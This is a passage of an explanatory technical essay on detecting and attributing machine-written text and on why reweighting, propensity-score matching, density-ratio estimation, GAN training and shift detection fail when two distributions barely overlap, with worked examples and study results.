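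Word order mattered little. A weighted sum of the frequencies of words and two-word phrases, which is about as close as real text comes to counting white pixels, was right 85.5% of the time. But some of the clues are strong. The first token alone gave about 50% accuracy, partly because ChatGPT often opened with words like "certainly". Accuracy levelled off after about 256 tokens.

Translation removes the original wording, so the models must also differ in what they write about and how much detail they give. Sun and colleagues attribute this to meaning, although a translation also keeps the order of the points and, roughly, the length. They retrained the classifier on the rewritten text, so these figures show how much evidence remains after rewriting, not how accurately the original classifier would label the rewritten text.

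Closely related sources are harder to separate. A classifier identified which of four sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, had written a text 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the texts all came from one model and only the method of picking words from its probabilities varied, pairs of methods were nearly indistinguishable, with accuracies of 50% to 60%. But a classifier could distinguish text Qwen2.5 wrote before its training as a chatbot from text it wrote afterwards 96.8% of the time. This is a reason to doubt that better models will be harder to detect, since the training that makes a model more useful can also give it a recognisable style.

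A classifier like this has to assign each response to one of the models whose text it was trained on. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT.

By late 2026, general-purpose language models could do the task without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. They showed Claude Fable 5.2 one text at a time, with no list of candidates. It named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35% of texts from the other companies' models. It named the exact model for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

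Some of the errors were systematic. Fable 5.2 and two other strong models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, which would explain the resemblance. Sun and colleagues showed that such training can make models' writing more alike. After they trained two different models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

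### How well does detection work in 2026?

Desai and colleagues also ran the largest recent test of telling human from machine-written text, using 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. One of them works for Pangram Labs, which sells one of the detectors tested. Pangram's detector and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each identified 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of the 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram's detector wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

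The documents averaged 751 words. If the scores followed bell curves, catching 97% of machine-written documents of that length, with one false alarm per 10,000 human-written ones, would correspond to an average of about 0.02 nats per word, the same order of magnitude as in the example above. A few telltale phrases may account for much of that average.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a smaller audit, reports similar results. Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, flagged none of 200 human texts and caught every text from three recent models. With only 200 human texts, however, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.5%.

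The very low false-alarm rates apply to clean data, from which Desai and colleagues left out non-English texts and those whose authorship they doubted. On news articles published after all the models were released, Gemini flagged 0.5% of those that Pangram classified as human, and other models flagged up to 5%. Some of these flags may be correct, because the articles' authorship isn't certain. The leading models also did worse on mixed texts, detecting the machine's part only 77–81% of the time when a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the prose. In the lightest version of one collection, the model had typically changed only 2% of the words, or about 15 in a text of 750.

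Detectors trained on narrower data can fail badly. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a standard neural network on texts from nine of ten sources, such as news and restaurant reviews, and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each source. The detector gave 3,019 of 5,000 human texts (60%) from the sources left out of training a probability of at least 95% of being machine-written.

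The same detectors still ranked a random machine text above a random human text from the same source 93% of the time. Much of the separation remained, but the cutoff was in the wrong place. Combining the original detector with one adapted to ten labelled examples of each class from the new source raised the share of machine texts caught, at a 1% false-alarm rate, from 59% to 69%.

In another collection that Shen and colleagues used, unfamiliar topics reduced accuracy much more than unfamiliar models did. Accuracy at sorting academic texts into human, machine and mixed was 93.7% for familiar models and 92.7% for new ones, but fell to 72.7% on English-exam essays. Commercial detectors and large language models were presumably trained on far more kinds of writing, which may be why their accuracy drops less. The failures therefore don't show that human and machine writing overlap on those topics.

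### When the detector has the wrong idea of human writing

The calculation of evidence per word assumed that the human distribution is known to the detector. But there is no single human distribution, as Schnell stresses, because a novelist, a lawyer and a schoolchild write differently. Even individual writers can be recognisable. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public.

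Suppose the detector compares the machine's distribution M with a model H′ of human writing, but the actual writer follows a distribution W. Writing K for relative entropy per word, the writer's average score per word is

K(W, H′) − K(W, M)

where a positive score counts as evidence of a machine. If the writer is closer to the machine than to the detector's model of a human, the score is positive, and it grows with length. At 0.01 nats per word, 1,000 words would produce odds of 22,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. Longer texts then make the false accusation more confident, which may be part of what happened with the unfamiliar topics.

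Schnell describes a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. The detectors relied heavily on how predictable the words were, and second-language writers often choose predictable words. Researchers who later built detectors specifically for essays from one graduate admissions test reported near-perfect accuracy and found no bias against non-native speakers.

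The distribution of machine-written text also shifts with every new model and every change of instructions. The exact-model results show that knowledge of it quickly goes out of date, though company styles seem to last longer.

Short texts are hard to classify even for a detector that knows both distributions. If the distributions differ by 0.01 nats per word, the best accuracy on a 50-word product review is 69%. If only 1% of reviews come from machines, the detector needs about 460 words of average evidence to reach even odds that a review is machine-written.

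How often a flag is correct also depends on the starting odds. In Schnell's example, a detector catches 95% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of essays are machine-written, only 16% of the flagged essays are. With the 97% detection rate and 0.01% false-alarm rate of the 2026 test, 99% of flags would be correct. At the 0.5% false-alarm rate that Gemini may have had on recent news, only 66% would be.

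## Which methods fail when two distributions no longer overlap?

Methods that use cases from one population to stand in for cases from another fail when the two no longer overlap, because the first population must contain cases that resemble those in the second. Extra features tend to separate populations, so adding them can ruin a comparison that worked well with only a few. Less overlap helps methods that tell populations apart, so a detector of machine-written text works better the less human and machine writing overlap.

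### Reweighting a sample

Suppose a hospital has tested a diagnostic program on its own patients and wants to know how accurate the program would be at a second hospital, where patients differ. *Importance weighting* gives each tested patient x a weight w = p(x)/q(x), where p is the distribution of patients at the second hospital and q the distribution at the first. Patients who are more typical of the second hospital count for more, and with enough tested patients, the weighted average accuracy approaches the program's accuracy there.

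The difficulty is that a few patients may get most of the weight. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise average. As a share of the sample, it tends to 1 divided by the average of w². For independent Gaussian features that each differ by δ, this is easy to calculate:

1. A single feature contributes a factor of exp(δx − δ²/2) to the weight, where x is a standard Gaussian variable at the first hospital.
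2. The square of this factor averages exp(δ²).
3. The features are independent, so these averages multiply to exp(dδ²). The effective share of the sample is therefore exp(−dδ²).

For δ = 0.1:

| Features (d) | Best accuracy at telling the populations apart | Effective share of the sample | Cases needed for an effective sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 90% | 111 |
| 100 | 69% | 37% | 272 |
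| 500 | 87% | 0.7% | about 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 0.005% | about 2.2 million |

With 1,000 features, about one case in 1,300 carries half of the total weight on average. In still higher dimensions, the largest weight approaches the total, so the effective sample size falls to 1. *Importance Sampling* (2015) describes this collapse of the weights.

Even that figure is too optimistic. With 10,000 features, the two population means are 10 standard deviations apart, but the most extreme of 1,000 patients from the first hospital is typically only about 3.2 standard deviations from the first hospital's mean in the direction of the second. That patient gets most of the weight but is still very different from a typical patient at the second hospital.

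*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) finds that when all features matter equally, the sample size must grow exponentially with the number of features. Matching the sampling distribution more closely to the target helps only up to a point. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) discusses neural networks trained to imitate the target distribution, so that their samples need only small corrections. It puts the limit for reweighting these samples somewhere between a hundred and a few thousand dimensions.

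### Long sequences

The same problem arises when each case is a sequence of steps. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes it in robotics-style decision problems, chemistry, climate science and language model training. The weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. If the steps are independent and each weight has variance v, the average squared weight after T steps is (1 + v)^T. With v = 0.001 and 10,000 steps, the effective sample size is about 0.005% of the actual sample size.

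Developers of language models have this problem when they train a new version of a model on text from a slightly older version. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that the importance weights can span several orders of magnitude over long transcripts. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces the product of the token weights with their geometric mean, which stays in a narrow range but introduces bias. If every token is 1% more likely under the new version, the true weight is 2.7 for a 100-token response and about 21,000 for a 1,000-token response, but the geometric mean is 1.01 for both. *VESPO* (2026) criticises the method for this dependence on length. Another option is to weight each token by the product only up to that token. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this has lower variance than the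 full product if the two versions differ later in the text.

Reweighting the old data cannot account for a step that the new process sometimes takes but the old one never does. If 1% of the new process's sequences include such a step and the process otherwise behaves identically, the total variation distance is only 0.01. The old data provide no information about that 1% of sequences but remain valid for the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they state that a single gap of this kind makes the two distributions of whole sequences mutually singular.

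### Comparing treated and untreated patients

In a medical study without random assignment, the treated patients may have been sicker to begin with, so researchers compare treated and untreated patients with similar recorded features. This works if the features capture everything that affects both treatment and outcome, and if every kind of patient had some chance of being in either group. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* that recording more features makes the first condition more plausible but the second less plausible, because it becomes easier to predict who gets the treatment.

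The probability that a patient with features x gets the treatment is the *propensity score*. Many modern methods assume *strict overlap*, which means that every patient's score lies between some η and 1 − η. Suppose half the patients are treated and η = 0.1. The likelihood ratio between the groups then always lies between 1/9 and 9, however many features there are, which limits how far apart the groups can be:

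1. The ratio averages 1 over the untreated group. A quantity that averages 1 and stays between 1/9 and 9 has a variance of at most (1 − 1/9)(9 − 1), or 7.1. In general the limit is 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the group averages of any weighted sum of features can differ by at most √7.1, or 2.67, of that sum's standard deviations.
3. Applying this to the direction in which the group means differ gives a limit on the average difference per feature:

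Average difference ≤ √(λ/d) × √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of a group's covariance matrix, which is the group's greatest variance in any direction. The limit holds for either group's λ, so the smaller λ gives the tighter limit. For independent features with variance 1, λ is 1. The average difference can then be at most 0.27 standard deviations with 100 features, 0.08 with 1,000 and 0.03 with 10,000. If the groups differ by 0.1 on each of 1,000 such features, strict overlap with η = 0.1 is impossible.

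D'Amour and colleagues also show that, under this assumption, no classifier can identify the treated patients with more than 90% accuracy, and the relative entropy between the groups is at most 1.76 nats across all features. As the number of features grows, the average feature can therefore add almost nothing that the earlier ones didn't already contain. Strongly correlated features can still differ a good deal between the groups, because they largely repeat one another. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the limit on the average difference never falls below about 0.84, however many features there are.

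For Gaussian features, any difference in means violates strict overlap because the likelihood ratio has no upper limit, but the violation can be mild. With one feature and δ = 0.1, only patients more than 20 standard deviations from the average have scores outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) distinguishes structural violations, where some patients have no chance of receiving one treatment, from practical ones, where the chance is tiny but not zero. A practical violation still allows a correct estimate in principle, but its variance will usually be very large.

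### What researchers can do about poor overlap

The common remedy is *trimming*, which drops patients with extreme propensity scores. If the groups differ by 0.1 on each independent Gaussian feature, keeping scores between 0.1 and 0.9 retains 95% of patients when there are 100 features, 18% when there are 1,000, and fewer than one in a million when there are 10,000. The result also applies only to the patients who remain. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) warns that the average effect among these patients may differ considerably from the effect in the whole population, particularly when treatment is rare.

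D'Amour and colleagues discuss several alternatives, each of which replaces overlap with another assumption. If treatment depends on only a few features, or on a hidden factor such as the severity of the disease, recording thousands of other features does no harm. Researchers can also model the outcome. If the treatment has the same effect on everyone, for instance, they can estimate that effect where the groups overlap and apply the estimate elsewhere. Or they can leave out features that predict treatment but have no other connection with the outcome, such as which of two equally good clinics a patient happened to visit.

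A more cautious approach is to report a range. Suppose 80% of patients could have received either treatment, and among them a drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points. The other 20% always get the drug, and 60% of them recover. Without the drug, anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered, so the effect in the whole population is between 0 and 20 points. That range is wide, but it doesn't require guessing what would have happened to patients who have no untreated counterparts.

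### Estimating a ratio from a nearly perfect classifier

Importance weights require the ratio p(x)/q(x), which researchers seldom know. They often estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish samples from p and q, using equal numbers of each. If the optimal classifier assigns a sample x probability c of coming from p, the ratio is c/(1 − c).

When the classes hardly overlap, a classifier can be nearly perfect and still give a very inaccurate estimate of the density ratio. Suppose the true ratio at some point is ten billion, but the classifier's output implies one million. Both correspond to a probability of practically 1, and the usual training penalty, −log c, differs by only about one millionth. The problem is worse if a linear rule separates the training sample completely, because scaling up its weights then always reduces the penalty, and the estimated ratio can grow without limit.

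Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the "density-chasm problem". In their experiments it appeared when the relative entropy exceeded about 20 nats. For Gaussian features with δ = 0.1, 20 nats corresponds to 4,000 features and a best possible accuracy of 99.9%. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the problem also appeared at about 13 nats in their one-dimensional example, where one Gaussian is a million times narrower than the other.

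Their solution replaces one easy classification problem with several harder ones:

1. Mix random pairs of cases from the two distributions in gradually changing proportions, which gives a series of intermediate data sets.
2. Train a classifier to tell each data set from the next, and convert its output into a ratio.
3. Multiply these ratios. The intermediate distributions cancel, leaving p(x)/q(x).

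With 10,000 features and δ = 0.1, nine intermediate data sets can divide the gap between the class means into ten steps of one standard deviation each. The best classifier for each step is only 69% accurate. In the one-dimensional example, Rhodes and colleagues got a better estimate using this method with 100 samples than using a single classifier with 100,000.

One weakness is that the method multiplies all the ratios at the same x, although each classifier was trained only on cases near its own step. Rhodes and colleagues didn't find this to be a problem in practice. Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues are less optimistic in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026). They study the average log ratio of two distributions over cases from a third, and prove that limited samples from the third leave an unavoidable uncertainty that grows with the gap between the first two. Intermediate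 distributions can't remove this uncertainty, because it remains even if the ratio is known exactly.

Newer methods replace the separate steps with a continuous path. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) made training on such paths faster and more accurate, including for Gaussians whose means differ by four standard deviations on every feature. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) reports a mean squared error of 0.72 at 40 nats, compared with 1,216 for an earlier continuous method. Each method could evaluate its neural network only twice, so some of the gap may reflect speed more than the accuracy each could reach with more evaluations.

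These methods can handle less overlap than earlier ones, but they still have a limit. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) says that its method may perform poorly when the distributions don't overlap, and recommends plotting histograms of the estimated log ratios for both groups to check. If the histograms are completely separate, the estimates are suspect.

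One can also compare p with an equal mixture of p and q, as *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) does. The ratio of p to this mixture never exceeds 2, so it is much easier to estimate than p/q. It is useful for comparing distributions but can't recover very large weights, because it is almost exactly 2 whether p/q is a million or ten billion.

### Training a generator against a discriminator

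A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of two neural networks. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell these images from real ones. Training changes the generator in the direction that makes the discriminator rate its images as more likely to be real. In early GANs, improving the discriminator often stopped the generator from improving.

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains why training a generator against a discriminator can fail when real and generated images barely overlap. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into 10,000 pixels can produce at most a 100-dimensional set of images. If real images also lie on a low-dimensional surface, the two surfaces will almost never coincide over any substantial area. A discriminator can then separate real from generated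 images perfectly, with an output that is constant around almost every image. Small changes to a generated image don't change that output, so the generator gets no gradient to learn from.

This separation has a different cause from the accumulation of many small differences. As in the earlier example of two features whose sum is fixed at a different value in each class, the classes are perfectly separable however close they are, and most measures of overlap give the same value whether the classes are close together or far apart.

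Arjovsky and Bottou tested this by stopping a generator's training at various stages and training a new discriminator against it. The discriminator became nearly perfect, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, and the generator's training signal fell by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 updates. A common alternative training rule avoided the vanishing signal, but its updates became large and erratic.

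They suggested adding noise to both real and generated images, which makes the distributions overlap again. If two parallel lines are 0.01 apart, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduces the best accuracy from 100% to 69%. They also recommended the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For the two lines it is 0.01, and it shrinks steadily as the lines approach each other.

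Researchers still face this problem, though they now have better tools. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) shows that even in a toy problem with a single real data point, training cycles without converging unless a penalty keeps the discriminator from becoming too steep. *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling* (2026) analyses discriminators with a hard limit on steepness, and treats overlapping and disjoint distributions separately because the results differ.

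In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a discriminator to refine image generators already trained by a method called flow matching. The discriminator judges the direction in which an image is changing as it emerges from noise, rather than the finished image. They could train it without a steepness penalty. Ten more passes through the data with this discriminator improved one generator's score on a standard measure of image quality from 8.26 to 3.63 (lower is better), while ten more passes of ordinary training worsened it slightly, to 8.64.

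### What a detected shift means

People who use a trained model often check whether new inputs still resemble the training inputs. One way is to train a classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier is almost perfect on held-out cases, their distributions barely overlap. Reweighting the training data on all the features will then fail, but the model may still work well on the new data.

Suppose a model uses one feature out of 10,000, and the other 9,999 each shift by 0.1 standard deviations. A second classifier, trained to distinguish new inputs from old ones, can do so almost without error. Yet the model's accuracy stays the same if the feature it uses keeps the same distribution and the same relation to the label. Accuracy can also fall when the inputs stay the same. If a company changes its definition of spam but receives the same emails, the old filter starts making mistakes, and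 comparing the new emails with the old ones won't reveal the change.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed. Under such a shift, a model's accuracy changes only if the inputs move towards or away from the cases it gets wrong. If those cases make up 10% of both the old and new data, accuracy is 90% on both, no matter how much else has changed.

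Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested detectors on seven shifts that reduced a model's accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points and seven that didn't. A test based on the maximum mean discrepancy caught the harmful shifts 68–100% of the time, but it also raised an alarm every time on five of the seven harmless ones. In one of these, on an income-prediction task, accuracy rose by 9.4 points, yet 12 of the 15 existing detectors raised an alarm practically every time.

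Nguyen and colleagues' own detector briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the new data while still getting a set of labelled old cases right. It raises an alarm if this is unusually easy. It raised no alarm on the income data, but it gave false alarms almost every time on two other harmless shifts. They argue that no detector that uses only the inputs can raise alarms for exactly the harmful shifts, because the inputs alone don't show where the model is wrong.

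A more direct check is to label a random sample of the new data. If the model gets 180 of 200 new cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 85% to 93%. This interval is valid even if a classifier can tell the new inputs from the old.
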